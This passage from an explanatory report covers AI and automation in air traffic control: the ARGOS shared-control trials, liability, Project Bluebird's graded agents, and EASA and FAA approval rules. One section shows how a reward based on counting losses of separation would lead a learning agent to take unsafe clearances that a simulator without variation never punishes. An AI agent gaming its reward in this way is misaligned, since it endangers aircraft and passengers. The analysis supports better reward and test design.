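| Climb at 2,000 feet a minute towards an aircraft 2,000 feet directly above | Vertical separation falls below 1,000 feet | Level off or descend | 30 seconds |

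The climb is the most dangerous. By the earlier estimates, an aircraft takes about 45 seconds to begin responding to a correction, so the two aircraft lose separation before anyone can prevent it.

But this ranking depends on the traffic. If the nearest aircraft at the higher levels is 100 miles away, the same climb leaves almost six minutes to correct a mistake, even if the two are flying head-on. A frequency change just before a crew needs an urgent turn could be far more dangerous. A list of instructions isn't enough to identify low-risk decisions, because the risk depends on whether somebody can notice an error and correct it before separation is lost.

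A simple flight can still involve high-risk decisions. Maastricht calls flights "basic" if they need little attention, such as those that cross the airspace at a constant level. One of these may spend several minutes 1,000 feet below a stream of traffic going the other way. It is easy to handle because it needs no instructions, but a mistaken climb would cause an immediate loss of separation. Engineers should therefore test both how rarely the software has to give an instruction and what would happen if that instruction were wrong.

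A simple flight can also become complex. An aircraft cruising at 36,000 feet may need to land at Amsterdam because a passenger is sick. On its way down to 24,500 feet it passes through eleven other levels used by cruising aircraft, so it could conflict with traffic that was irrelevant a minute earlier. A thunderstorm is worse because it affects many flights at once. If six aircraft ask to fly around it, all six become complex, and so may the flights whose paths they cross.

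### Delft's experiments with shared traffic

Six Maastricht controllers have tried out the division of flights at Level 2 in a simulator (De Rooij, Tisza and Borst, 2024, *Flight-Based Control Allocation*). Each worked the same traffic for 90 minutes, with an average of 21 flights in the airspace at once and a peak of 30. A controller would normally handle 20 to 25 in an area of that size.

The controllers could give any flight to the computer and take it back at any time. The computer kept its own flights apart and brought them to their exit levels, but it could change only their levels, not their headings or routes. Controllers had to resolve any conflict between one of their flights and one of the computer's. The screen showed a suggestion for whether the controller or the computer should take each flight, based on a different rule for each controller. Some rules divided flights by how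 much they had to climb or descend, others by sector.

Most of the controllers ignored the suggestions but still gave the computer many flights. Together, the six controlled flights themselves for only 23% of the total flight time, yet they issued 51% of all instructions. Many would take a flight for less than a minute, give it a shortcut that the computer could not, and hand it back. This probably explains why the reported workload did not fall as the computer's share of the flights rose. A centre that wants to measure how much work ARGOS saves should count instructions and decisions as well as flights.

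After ten minutes of training, the controllers did not trust the software, but most of their trust returned once they had seen it work. They complained that it did not show what it planned to do next, particularly where it would start a climb or descent. Only one of the six considered the arrangement teamwork.

All six controllers paid less attention to the computer's flights, although they knew they were still responsible for them. In one run, a conflict alert surprised a controller who had not noticed that one of his aircraft was converging with one of the computer's. The computer's flights were shown in blue, and he said the other aircraft had emerged from "a sea of blue aircraft". One missed conflict in six runs is too little evidence to estimate how often this would happen, but it shows a weakness in dividing the work this way, because the controller was responsible for conflicts involving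 flights he was no longer watching.

The researchers suggest making the computer responsible for these mixed conflicts, but they point out that the controller and the computer might then keep reacting to each other. If both descend their aircraft to solve the same conflict, neither manoeuvre helps, as at Überlingen. The simplest protection is a fixed rule for who acts. It would be better still for one of them to control both aircraft, so de Rooij and colleagues recommend dividing flights between them according to how the flights interact.

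Two later experiments in the thesis support this. In the first, controllers rated the complexity of single flights in real traffic. They disagreed about many flights but reliably identified the simplest and the most complex, so an allocation rule may not need adjusting to each controller. Their ratings depended mainly on how a flight interacted with others nearby. In the second, controllers preferred a rule that took account of interactions to one that divided traffic by flow alone, and the interaction rule was slightly more efficient.

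The interaction rule still has to allow for things that flight data may not show. In the first experiment, one controller kept control of a slow Beluga cargo aircraft even though it flew level all the way. It was close to the bottom of Maastricht's airspace, where it might have met traffic controlled by another centre.

These results make the second path look workable, but the conditions were easy. In the first experiment there was no wind, pilots obeyed instantly and nobody used the radio. More importantly, de Rooij excluded automation failures from all the experiments.

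### When the automation stops

At Level 3, ARGOS is supposed to alert the controller when a flight goes beyond what the software can handle. The controller can keep watching or take the flight back, which returns the system to Level 2. This should be manageable if the alert comes several minutes ahead and concerns one or two aircraft. It is much harder in a storm, when many flights exceed the software's limits together. The software should then hand back both aircraft in a conflict at the same time, because a controller who gets only one has to solve a mixed conflict, with the other aircraft still under the software's control.

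The second way is for the software to fail completely. At the average traffic in the Delft experiment, a controller who kept 23% of the flights would have about five and suddenly get 16 more. Five aircraft make 10 pairs and 21 make 210, so the controller would have 200 new pairs to consider. Just looking at each new flight for ten seconds would take 160 seconds.

This is enough time if the software has followed the fail-safe method that trainee controllers learn. For example, if it guarantees separation for the next eight minutes, the controller can finish looking at the new flights with more than five minutes to spare. But if it has let two aircraft approach each other because it planned to turn one of them in two minutes, they could lose separation before the controller has found them. ARGOS therefore needs to avoid plans that depend on a later instruction, even when they would save fuel.

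ARGOS could also fail after sending a clearance to climb but before the crew answers. The controller may then see an aircraft at 34,000 feet without knowing that its crew is about to leave that level. A separate system should keep a list of unanswered clearances and display it if ARGOS stops. The screen must also show that ARGOS has stopped, as investigators recommended for conflict alerts after the Überlingen collision.

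Traffic limits matter most. Hendrickx lists "less stress but more traffic" among the benefits of ARGOS, but as with resolution advice, the extra traffic overloads the controller if the software fails. A centre could keep a second controller available, though that would give up part of the gain. At night there may be few enough aircraft for one person to take back all of them, which is a good reason to introduce ARGOS at night first. But the controller would still have to be awake and aware of the traffic after hours of having almost nothing to do.

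A useful trial would stop the software without warning at different times and traffic levels, then record how long controllers took to find the next conflict and whether they solved it. Until someone runs such a trial, Maastricht has evidence that controllers can share traffic with the software while it is working, but no evidence that they can take over its traffic when it fails.

### Who would be liable

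The executive controller, who talks to the pilots and has final authority over the sector, is currently legally responsible for its traffic. De Rooij describes this as a barrier to letting software decide and act by itself. Eurocontrol has used a method called the Legal Case to examine what would change under ARGOS. *The legal case* (Sartor, Contissa and colleagues, 2013) presented the first version of this method as a way to manage liability risks in automated air traffic systems, in advance or afterwards.

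Hendrickx reports that claims are expected to shift from the people operating the system towards organisations and manufacturers, and from negligence to defects. To prove negligence, a victim generally has to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care. A defect claim usually depends on whether the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect, so it can succeed even if nobody was careless.

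Suppose ARGOS wrongly clears one of its own flights to climb, the controller does not notice, and an accident follows. If the centre had told controllers to leave those flights to the software, it would be hard to argue that the controller was careless. The victims' lawyers would look instead at the software's design, its testing and the decision to give it that flight. Eurocontrol could face claims over all three, since it is developing ARGOS and also runs the centre that would use it.

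This would be fairer than holding controllers responsible for flights they have good reason not to watch, as in the Delft experiment. But controllers could still be liable for negligence if they ignored an alert or gave the software a flight it was known to be unable to handle.

Frequent handovers would make the question harder. Across the six runs that de Rooij and colleagues report, controllers took control of 116 flights for a minute or less before handing them back. If one of those aircraft had later come too close to another, the cause might have been the controller's shortcut, the computer's next instruction or both. A court could determine which only if the system had recorded who controlled the flight at each moment, what information the controller and the computer each had, and which instructions the aircraft had received.

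## Project Bluebird and AI agents marked on a trainee controllers' course

Project Bluebird, a British research partnership, asked the instructors who mark trainee controllers to mark two programs, Hawk and Falcon. The programs choose and issue every instruction in a simulated sector, which in real airspace would be automated routing. A control centre needs to know how well software controls traffic before giving it its own flights, as Maastricht plans to do.

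The partners in Project Bluebird are NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. When the University of Exeter announced the £13.75 million project in 2021, the aim was to build the world's first AI system to control a section of airspace in live trials. More than 40 specialists work on it, according to NATS's *Project Bluebird*. The partners have since described a more cautious plan. The Turing Institute told Karp and Iannotta, writing for the magazine *Aerospace America*, that the partners would see how far they could get towards an independent controller and then step back to uses that are realistic sooner.

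### A copy of London's airspace

The agents work in a digital twin of the 32 en-route sectors that NATS controls from its London centre. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) explains how the twin combines recorded and simulated traffic. A researcher chooses a sector for the agent to control. Aircraft outside that sector follow the recorded paths of real flights. When an aircraft passes to the agent's control, it becomes a simulated flight that follows the agent's instructions.

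As with real traffic, an agent in the twin has incomplete information. It receives a wind forecast, but the aircraft fly in a different wind that it cannot observe. A simple simulated pilot adds a delay before each aircraft responds. The twin also draws each aircraft's climb or descent from a range of plausible ones, using a model trained on past flights, so identical instructions can produce different paths.

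The same model can instead give a single most likely path. Pepper and colleagues tested this on a week of descents by Boeing 737-800s in July 2019. Its predicted descent rate was off by an average of 566 feet a minute, compared with 1,009 for Eurocontrol's BADA. Even the smaller error is slightly larger than the one that hid a conflict in the earlier climb example.

The twin runs a single sector at about 50 times real speed, so an agent that needed 10,000 hours of practice could get it in just over eight days. NATS has also begun using the twin to assess applicants for controller training.

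### Hawk and Falcon

Hawk's developers divided its expert rules into two sets. One keeps aircraft safe and resolves conflicts. The other then shortens each flight's path and reduces the time it spends below its cruising level, where possible. For example, if two aircraft on the same route need to swap levels, Hawk can first turn them away from each other so that they cross levels at a safe sideways distance.

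Falcon plans the whole route of every aircraft through the sector as a series of waypoints and levels. Twelve aircraft with four waypoints each need 144 numbers, since a waypoint has two map coordinates and a level. Falcon searches for good values with an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES:

1. It creates many random variations of the current plan.
2. It scores each one for safety, efficiency and whether the aircraft leave the sector as agreed.
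3. It moves the centre of the search towards the best-scoring variations.
4. It adjusts how widely, and in which combinations, it varies the numbers next time.

The last step lets it learn, for instance, that moving two successive waypoints together works better than moving either alone. Falcon repeats the cycle until the plan is good enough.

Neither Hawk nor Falcon is a deep-learning controller. Pepper and colleagues count five mature agents built with the twin, at least one of which uses reinforcement learning, but the published grades cover only these two.

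### The exam

New trainees at NATS take a five-month basic course that follows CAA requirements. They attend classes and practise on about 30 simulator exercises in Medway, a fictional sector, then take final exercises they have not seen before. Carvell and colleagues rebuilt both sets of exercises in the twin. They let the agents' developers use the practice exercises freely and kept the final ones hidden.

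The college assesses trainees on six competencies. After 15 workshops with controllers and instructors, the researchers kept four for the agents: safety, controlling, planning and coordination. They left out communication, because the agents send instructions as computer commands, and human factors, which includes a trainee's attitude and resilience.

Each agent controlled three 30-minute final exercises. An instructor watched each run, graded every competency on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and wrote a report explaining the grades. A certified assessor then considered the reports together and judged each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass. There is no fixed pass mark, and an assessor will usually forgive a small isolated error but not a repeated flaw in technique.

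This kind of exam depends on instructors applying similar standards. To check this, Carvell and colleagues replayed 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents, and had at least seven instructors mark each one independently. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 when markers' rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. W was 0.64, far higher than when the researchers shuffled the scores at random. The average correlation between pairs of instructors was 0.59.

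Instructors' scores need little consistency to beat random ones, and a reliability of 0.59 leaves room for considerable disagreement between any two instructors. By a standard formula, the average of seven markers would have a reliability of about 0.9, but each exam run has only one marker. The assessor's review of three reports partly compensates for this. Instructors were as consistent in marking agents as in marking trainees, which is reassuring, but this would not reveal a bias they all shared.

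The twin must also reproduce the exercises accurately, because a small error in an aircraft's path could remove a conflict the college had designed. The researchers fed trainees' recorded instructions into the twin and compared the resulting paths with those from the college simulator.

| Final exercise | Trainee runs compared | Average sideways error | Average vertical error | Aircraft within the limits |
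|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0.25 miles | 10 feet | 100% |
| 2 | 16 | 0.26 miles | 32 feet | 97.9% |
| 3 | 12 | 0.17 miles | 37 feet | 92.1% |

The limits were 2.5 miles and 500 feet, half the minimum separation. They are generous, because two aircraft each 2.5 miles out of place could pass safely when they were meant to conflict. But the average errors were about a tenth of the limits or less, and the researchers checked by hand that the aircraft outside the limits did not change the intended conflicts.

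### The grades

| Agent and test | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |

Falcon's one success in January was a perfect score for coordination, which it achieved because its developers had made the agreed exit conditions a constraint on every plan. Falcon's solutions looked less like the methods the college teaches, because it tends to choose a highly optimised path over an orderly, repeatable one. Hawk scored higher than Falcon for controlling because its rules came from controllers, but not high enough to satisfy the assessor.

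Instructors' written comments gave Hawk's developers specific faults to correct. Three aircraft had missed their exit levels. One was so high that it affected two sectors above, and Hawk had not tried to have it circle to lose height. Hawk also seemed to make short-term plans without considering the wider traffic. The developers changed its rules to give exit levels more priority, find conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. In August every aircraft left at its agreed level, and the assessor found a consistent method of planning.

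Some of the improvement may be specific to the exam. Carvell and colleagues checked the twin's accuracy on only three final exercises, so Hawk probably took the same three in both rounds. Its developers had also read detailed reports of its first-round mistakes before the second round. A third round on new exercises would show how much of the improvement carries over.

In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control companies, Richard Cannon of NATS gave a different explanation for one agent's failure. He said the researchers had to limit how far ahead it planned so that it could keep up with the exam in real time, and it then struggled with long-term planning and teamwork. He blamed processing power, not the agent's logic, and said the team would test it again later in the year. He did not name the agent. If he meant Hawk, the only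 one with a published second result, his explanation fits poorly with the changes its developers later made to its rules.

Pepper and colleagues describe Hawk's August result as close to a passing grade. This is true by the number of competencies passed, but the one Hawk failed matters most in a control room.

### Keeping aircraft apart and ensuring they stay apart

Falcon failed safety even though no aircraft lost separation in any of its exercises. Similarly, the assessor commented that Hawk had maintained separation throughout but had issued one unsafe clearance and failed to ensure separation six times. The comment is undated, but Carvell and colleagues quote it after describing the August test, so it probably comes from then.

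Maintaining separation means that the aircraft stayed far enough apart. The fail-safe method aims to ensure separation, which means that the aircraft would have stayed far enough apart even if a crew had been slow, the wind had changed or the controller had been unable to speak to them again.

Suppose aircraft A is at 36,000 feet and has to leave the sector at 32,000. Aircraft B is coming the other way at 34,000 feet, 56 miles ahead, and both are flying at 480 knots. They will come within 5 miles of each other in 191 seconds. To descend through B's level, A must be at 33,000 feet or lower by then. An agent predicts that the crew will respond in 20 seconds and descend at 1,500 feet a minute, so it clears A straight down to 32,000 feet.

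| Crew's delay | Descent rate | A's level when the aircraft are 5 miles apart | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1,500 feet a minute | 32,000 feet | 2,000 feet below B |
| 60 seconds | 1,500 feet a minute | 32,725 feet | 1,275 feet below B |
| 20 seconds | 1,000 feet a minute | 33,150 feet | 850 feet below B, separation lost |
| 60 seconds | 1,000 feet a minute | 33,817 feet | 183 feet below B, separation lost |

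The descent in the last two rows is 500 feet a minute slower than expected, a difference smaller than the average error of the twin's prediction for a Boeing 737-800. A controller using the fail-safe method would first clear A only to 35,000 feet. A then stays 1,000 feet above B however slowly the crew responds, and A can continue down once B is 5 miles behind, a little under four minutes after the first instruction.

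Wind can have the same effect when aircraft cross at the same level. Suppose A is due to cross just ahead of B at right angles in ten minutes, missing it by 6 miles. If A meets a headwind 15 knots stronger than forecast, it falls 2.5 miles behind schedule and the two pass just over 4 miles apart.

The order of instructions matters too. The assessor noted that Hawk had applied headings "retrospectively" to its unsafe clearance, apparently meaning that it first changed an aircraft's level and then turned aircraft to make the change safe. If the radio had failed between the two instructions, nothing would have kept the aircraft apart.

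This method is useful for a computer that can check every aircraft each time the radar updates, even if trainees learn it because people forget things. It helps when the crew cannot hear the next instruction or the computer stops. As with ARGOS, whoever takes over from a failed agent has far more time if the agent has left every aircraft on a safe path.

### Why a count of losses misses the problem

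In the exam, the aircraft behaved like those in the college simulator. The exercises do not use the twin's model of how real aircraft vary, although Carvell and colleagues want to design scenarios that do. An agent could therefore issue a risky clearance in every run without causing a loss of separation, and only the instructor would recognise the risk.

Three exercises without a loss of separation are also very weak evidence of how often an agent loses separation. An agent that did so in 63% of such exercises would still have a 5% chance of completing three without a loss. Assessors can learn much more from the unsafe clearance and the six other failures. If all seven occurred in one set of exercises, there was about one every 13 minutes.

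A count of losses of separation causes more trouble when it is used as a reward for an agent that learns by practice. In the example, suppose that holding A at 35,000 feet forces it to fly 4 extra miles to reach its exit level, and that the reward deducts one point for each extra mile and 1,000 for a loss of separation. If the immediate descent leads to a loss of separation one time in 500, it loses an average of 2 points, while holding A loses 4, so the agent will learn to take the risk.

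A penalty of 10,000 points would reverse that choice, but only if the simulator sometimes produces a slow crew or a slow descent. If every simulated crew responds in 20 seconds and descends at 1,500 feet a minute, the immediate descent never fails in training, so the penalty has no effect, however large it is. Even with realistic variation, the agent would have to try this descent about 1,500 times for a 95% chance of at least one failure.

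A better reward would be based on the clearance itself. After each instruction, the simulator could run ahead without further instructions, using several crew delays and a range of winds and descent rates, and deduct points if aircraft lost separation in any run. The agent would then lose points every time it took the risk. Pepper and colleagues include indicators of assured safety among the twin's measurements, alongside the number of losses of separation. Designers would still have to decide how slow a crew to allow for, because almost no clearance is safe against every possible delay. Instructors make that judgement from experience, and their marked exercises could help set the limits.

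### What other learning controllers measure

Researchers often judge learning agents by different standards. The MAHALO trials, for example, measured whether controllers accepted advice produced by reinforcement learning. A controller might accept a heading without considering what would happen if the crew were slow to turn.

Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), members of the Bluebird team, report in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* that learning agents that can make changes of any size often issue a stream of tiny changes to heading or speed, which no crew could follow by radio. A method called online action-stacking combines them, so ten turns of 2 degrees might become one instruction to turn 20 degrees. This makes the agent easier to work with, but the combined instruction can be just as unsafe.

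Kent and colleagues also warn that researchers often simplify the airspace so that several learning agents can train together successfully. A high score in such a simulation is weak evidence of how an agent would do on the NATS course, where it must also meet exit levels and stay inside the sector.

The project has so far used language models for a different job. Pepper and colleagues describe software that uses one to turn a written description into a traffic scenario. The software should be judged on whether the scenario matches the description, for example whether two aircraft that are supposed to conflict actually do. An error would spoil a test or a training exercise. A language model that issued clearances would need the same evidence as Hawk that it ensures separation, and a fluent explanation of a clearance would not provide it.

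### What the exam leaves out

Passing the basic course would not have qualified either agent to control real aircraft. Human trainees who pass this first stage go on to more advanced training.

Medway contains the main kinds of en-route conflict, but an agent that works well in this one sector may have rules or settings that suit its particular routes. The agents did not have to negotiate with neighbouring sectors, because the exercises fixed the agreed levels in advance and made all of them achievable. A controller at work may have to arrange another level when the next sector cannot take an aircraft at the agreed one. The researchers can also switch off the wind for agents that cannot handle it.

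The lack of radio speech affects other grades besides communication. The twin lets an agent instruct several aircraft at the same moment. If each instruction and readback takes 15 seconds by voice, the last of six aircraft waits 75 seconds for its turn and flies 10 nautical miles in that time at 480 knots. A plan that works when all six turn together could fail on a real frequency. The agents also had no readbacks to check, so the course could not test whether they would notice a wrong one.

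In an earlier test using real traffic patterns, an agent controlled recorded flights in the London Middle sector, between 20,000 and 30,000 feet, while human controllers handled the sector above. The controllers then commented on the agent's performance. Karp and Iannotta report that the Turing Institute called the results "promising", but they give no grades or figures to compare with the exam.

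### Mallard and the check for lost radio

A later agent, Mallard, checks for ensured separation as it plans. It follows rules, like Hawk, but simulates each plan before using it. Kent and colleagues designed it for airspace in which aircraft follow fixed satellite-guided routes, each with a parallel lane 3.5 miles to either side. The two outer lanes are 7 miles apart, so aircraft in them remain at least 5 miles apart even if each strays up to a mile towards the other. But the navigation standard requires aircraft to stay within that mile for only 95% of flying time, so the spacing gives strong protection without guaranteeing separation.

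Mallard begins with the most efficient plan for every aircraft and simulates up to an hour ahead. It repeats the simulation with different winds and slower pilot responses, and checks what would happen if nobody could give the aircraft another instruction for 15 minutes. In the example above, the last check would expose a descent that depended on a later correction.

When Mallard finds a conflict, it tries solutions from a ranked list, such as moving both aircraft to outer lanes or changing one aircraft's level. It then simulates the whole sector again, because solving one conflict may create another. If three successive changes don't produce a safe plan, it goes back and tries a different solution. If every combination fails, it sends the two aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a controller. Mallard also acts when a condition is met instead of at a set time. For example, it might return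 an aircraft to its route once another has passed, so a change in the wind delays the turn without making it unsafe.

These checks take a lot of computing. With five possible solutions to each conflict and up to three changes, Mallard might have to simulate 156 plans. At 50 times real speed, an hour of traffic takes 72 seconds to simulate, so checking every plan one after another would take about three hours, and longer if Mallard also allowed for different winds and pilots. Mallard is supposed to repeat its cycle every few seconds. It will usually find a solution much sooner, and several processors could work at once, but it would need the most computing in a busy sector with many linked conflicts, where it would also have the least time. Shortening its look-ahead, as the researchers did for one agent in the first exam, would weaken the check that distinguishes it from Hawk.

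Mallard also plans with the same digital twin that the researchers use to test it. If some aircraft descend more slowly than the twin predicts, Mallard may choose an unsafe clearance that may still appear safe in the exam. A test in the college's own simulator would be more independent. Kent and colleagues report that Mallard resolved conflicts in a few of the course's scenarios and that controllers recognised its reasoning, but they give no grades.

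The partners planned a live trial for 2026, in which an agent would receive real-time data from the London centre and instruct digital copies of the aircraft, with no connection back to the control room. They do not appear to have published any results. Such a trial would test an agent on real traffic without risk to anyone. But real pilots would not hear the agent's instructions, so the twin would still have to simulate their response times.

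## How AI in air traffic control is approved in Europe and the United States

Before an agent like Mallard could instruct real aircraft, a regulator would have to accept the evidence that it was safe. In Europe, that decision falls mainly to EASA and the national authorities, and EASA is still writing the rules for machine-learning software. In the United States, the FAA both runs and oversees air traffic control, so it approves its own systems.

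### Why tracing code fails for a learned model

An ordinary conflict alert might be required to sound when a straight-line prediction puts two aircraft within 5 miles and 1,000 feet of each other in the next two minutes. A programmer turns this requirement into a few lines of code. A reviewer can trace the requirement to those lines, and any line back to the requirement that justifies it. Testers then check that their tests have run every line, in case a forgotten instruction would affect only an unusual flight.

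Now suppose a small neural network does the job. It takes 20 numbers about two aircraft, passes them through two layers of 100 units, and gives the probability that they will lose separation. Training sets 12,301 internal numbers, and none of them corresponds to the requirement. The code that runs the network only multiplies, adds and compares, and would be the same if the network had learned something useless. A reviewer could trace all of the code and still not know whether the alarm would sound. Measuring how many lines the tests run doesn't help either, because a few inputs will run every line.

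The American standards body SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have worked together on standards for AI in aviation since 2019. Their gap analysis, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), examined why engineers cannot reliably apply existing standards to AI. Their later presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), lists the assumptions in those standards that fail for AI: that engineers write down what they know as requirements, that people design software other people can read, and that code traces back to a function.

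Hawk and Mallard mostly avoid the problem because they follow written rules.

### What EASA asks developers to show

EASA uses learning assurance instead of tracing. Learning assurance is evidence that developers controlled the data and the training well enough for others to trust the result. An imaginary alert for one en-route centre, based on the network above, can illustrate the steps.

The developers first state the intended function in terms that testers can measure, such as "warn the controller at least 90 seconds before two aircraft lose separation" rather than "improve safety". EASA also suggests asking which decisions the system may influence and what it should not be used for. A safety assessment of what a late or missing warning could lead to then determines the assurance level.

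Developers next define the operational domain, which might cover aircraft above 24,500 feet flying at 300 to 520 knots, with a radar update every 4 to 8 seconds, and exclude military formations. Collecting data for every combination of conditions is harder than listing the ranges. Five conditions with ten values each make 100,000 combinations, so a million examples would average only ten per combination, and data from ordinary traffic would contain no examples of many of them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) argues that EASA gives developers only limited guidance on turning assumptions about operations into evidence about a model. This gap is serious because a condition that developers leave out of the domain will probably also be missing from the training data and the tests.

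The data must represent the whole domain, come from known sources and have correct labels. Correct labels are especially hard to assign for a conflict alert. If a controller turned an aircraft two minutes before it would have lost separation, the recording shows two aircraft passing safely, and the network would learn that the situation needed no warning. The developers would have to work out what would have happened without the turn and relabel the case. Real losses of separation are also rare, so most examples would have to come from simulation.

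During training, the developers record their choices so that another team could repeat the work. They need a network flexible enough to capture real patterns but not so flexible that it fits noise in the training data. When they are satisfied with the network, they freeze it.

During verification, the developers test the frozen network on separate data. A high average can hide poor results on rare cases. If one conflict in 50 involves a steep climb, the network could detect 99% of all conflicts but only 80% of those. The developers also test the network again on the control centre's own computers, because converting the network's numbers to another format can change borderline results.

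Robustness tests check how a system handles small or awkward changes to its inputs. For example, moving an aircraft by a tenth of a mile, which is within normal radar error, should not switch off an alarm for two aircraft heading straight at each other. Testers also try missing positions, duplicate tracks and conditions at the edge of the domain.

EASA treats explanations for users separately from those for developers and investigators. A controller with two minutes to resolve a conflict needs to see which two aircraft are involved, and where and when they will be closest. An investigator needs the recorded inputs, the version of the network and perhaps an analysis of which inputs raised the estimated probability of a conflict.

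The last step is monitoring in service. The centre compares warnings with what happened and investigates if the error rate passes a set limit. A new aircraft type or route can make the training data out of date even if the software has not changed. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article on EASA's proposal, the agency does not permit certified systems to keep learning while in use. If the alert kept learning, its test results would soon no longer apply to the network in use. Developers instead retrain the model offline and take the new version through a controlled change.

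Even if the developers complete every step, they can only claim that the alert's failure rate stays below a given limit within the stated conditions, not that it will sound in a particular case. SAE International and EUROCAE write that safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Where the evidence falls short, EASA's concept paper lets developers reduce the remaining risk in another way. Here they could keep the old straight-line alert running alongside the network.

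### The European rules in late 2026

The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. These requirements apply to aviation indirectly. Article 108 changes the EU's basic aviation law so that lawmakers must take them into account when writing aviation rules for AI safety components, including rules for air traffic management. Once EASA and the European Commission finish these rules, aviation law will contain most of a control centre's duties for such AI.

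EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* divides the rulemaking plan into four parts. EASA first proposes a general framework and then guidance on how to comply with it. After that, it adapts the rules for each area of aviation that Article 108 covers, and finally those for other areas, such as aerodromes. It expects to amend the regulations on air traffic service providers, controllers' licences and ground equipment.

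| Document | What it adds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, second issue | Guidance on machine learning at Levels 1 and 2 | Published in March 2024, not binding |
| NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment | General specifications for trustworthy AI | Published on 10 November 2025, not adopted by September 2026 |
| Second notice | Links from those specifications to the existing rules | Planned for 2026, still to come in September |
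| Concept paper, proposed third issue | Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, such as written rules | Draft of June 2026, comments closed on 12 August |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | An industry method for supervised learning | Draft in late October 2026, due on 31 December |

*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that comments on the first notice had closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) said the agency hoped the framework would allow "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". Developers don't have to wait for the framework to become law, because EASA can already apply objectives from the concept paper to an individual project.

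The industry standard is narrower than EASA's drafts. Its first issue covers aircraft and air traffic systems, but only supervised models that stop learning before they enter service. It leaves out human factors and information security, and goes no higher than level 2, the second-strictest of the four European assurance levels for air traffic software. EASA's two worked examples, at levels 3 and 4, fall within that limit. Software that issued clearances with nobody checking them would probably need level 1, so a developer could not use the standard for the machine-learned parts of such software.

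In August 2025 the two bodies were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, later listed publication for the end of 2026 and, for June 2027, a study of what reinforcement learning would require. EASA's guidance on reinforcement learning may therefore reach developers some time before the industry agrees on how to follow it.

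### How ground equipment gets its class

Regulation (EU) 2023/1768 classifies air traffic equipment by what it does, whether or not it contains AI. EASA maintains detailed specifications for the three routes to approval. The examples in the table follow from the regulation's wording, though EASA could classify a particular product differently.

| Route | Who vouches for the equipment | What it covers | Example |
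|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | EASA | Communication between controllers and pilots, and functions that help controllers separate aircraft or prevent collisions | A conflict alert, or software that issues clearances |
| Declaration | An approved manufacturer | Communication between ground sites, navigation and surveillance | A radar |
| Statement of compliance | Usually the air traffic service provider | Other functions, including flow management | A tool that plans traffic before departure |

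As with assurance levels, the class depends on how people use a model. A climb-rate model in a flow management tool would need only a statement of compliance, but if it were part of a conflict alert, EASA would examine it for the certificate.

The regulation puts conflict alerts and automated clearances in the same class, although they have very different levels of authority. Assurance levels and a separate regulation, 2017/373, have to make up for this. Regulation 2017/373 requires the service provider to argue that each change will be safe as a whole, including procedures, training and staffing. A certificate for clearance software would not establish how many aircraft one controller could safely take back control of if the software stopped.

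### Full and independent verification

EASA holds that a tool may not need qualification if its output is fully and independently verified, and it applies this principle to AI tools that approved organisations use. The requirements for full verification and for independent verification each rule out many cases.

Suppose a manufacturer uses AI to pick 2,000 difficult encounters from a year of radar recordings to test a new conflict alert. An engineer could examine all 2,000 and confirm that they are difficult, but this would not show whether the AI missed a whole type of encounter. To check that, the engineer would need to search the rest of the recordings with an independent method, which rules out a model trained on the same examples.

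EASA has no authority over SMART, but the system would probably fail the same test. Although specialists review each recommendation, they can hardly recalculate a forecast that draws on 200 data streams. They check whether a new route looks sensible and largely have to trust the predicted congestion.

### The FAA as operator and overseer

The FAA's Air Traffic Organization runs the American control centres. In 2005 the FAA set up a separate office, the Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service, to supervise that organization. A company that builds a control tool for the FAA does not need a certificate from an outside regulator, because the FAA is both the customer and the regulator.

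When the FAA changes a ground system, it uses a process called safety risk management:

1. Staff describe the change and the system around it.
2. They list what could go wrong.
3. They estimate how severe and how likely each hazard would be.
4. They combine the two in a table that rates the risk as low, medium or high.
5. They decide how to reduce the risk and how to monitor it afterwards.

A high risk must be reduced before the change goes ahead, using measures the oversight office has approved. For a planning tool, one hazard would be a forecast that misses a surge of traffic. How severe the hazard is would depend on whether the supervisor still had a spare controller.

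The process works for any technology, but someone must supply the likelihoods, and for a learned model this raises the same problem that EASA's steps are meant to solve. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles for dealing with it but does not specify how much evidence is enough. The roadmap covers both the safety of AI and the use of AI to improve safety. It distinguishes learned AI, which engineers freeze before use, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. The agency wants to begin with low-risk uses and rely on industry standards where it can.

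*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an American report on a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, recommends new standards and certification processes specifically for AI. It covers aircraft systems, which companies build and the FAA approves. Ground systems for air traffic control raise much the same difficulties, but the FAA would be applying any new standard for them to itself.

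Having both jobs gives the FAA some advantages. It owns the traffic recordings, can try a tool at one site and can withdraw it within hours. The danger is that the leaders who announce a launch date also run the organisation that decides whether the system is ready.

### Has anyone assessed SMART?

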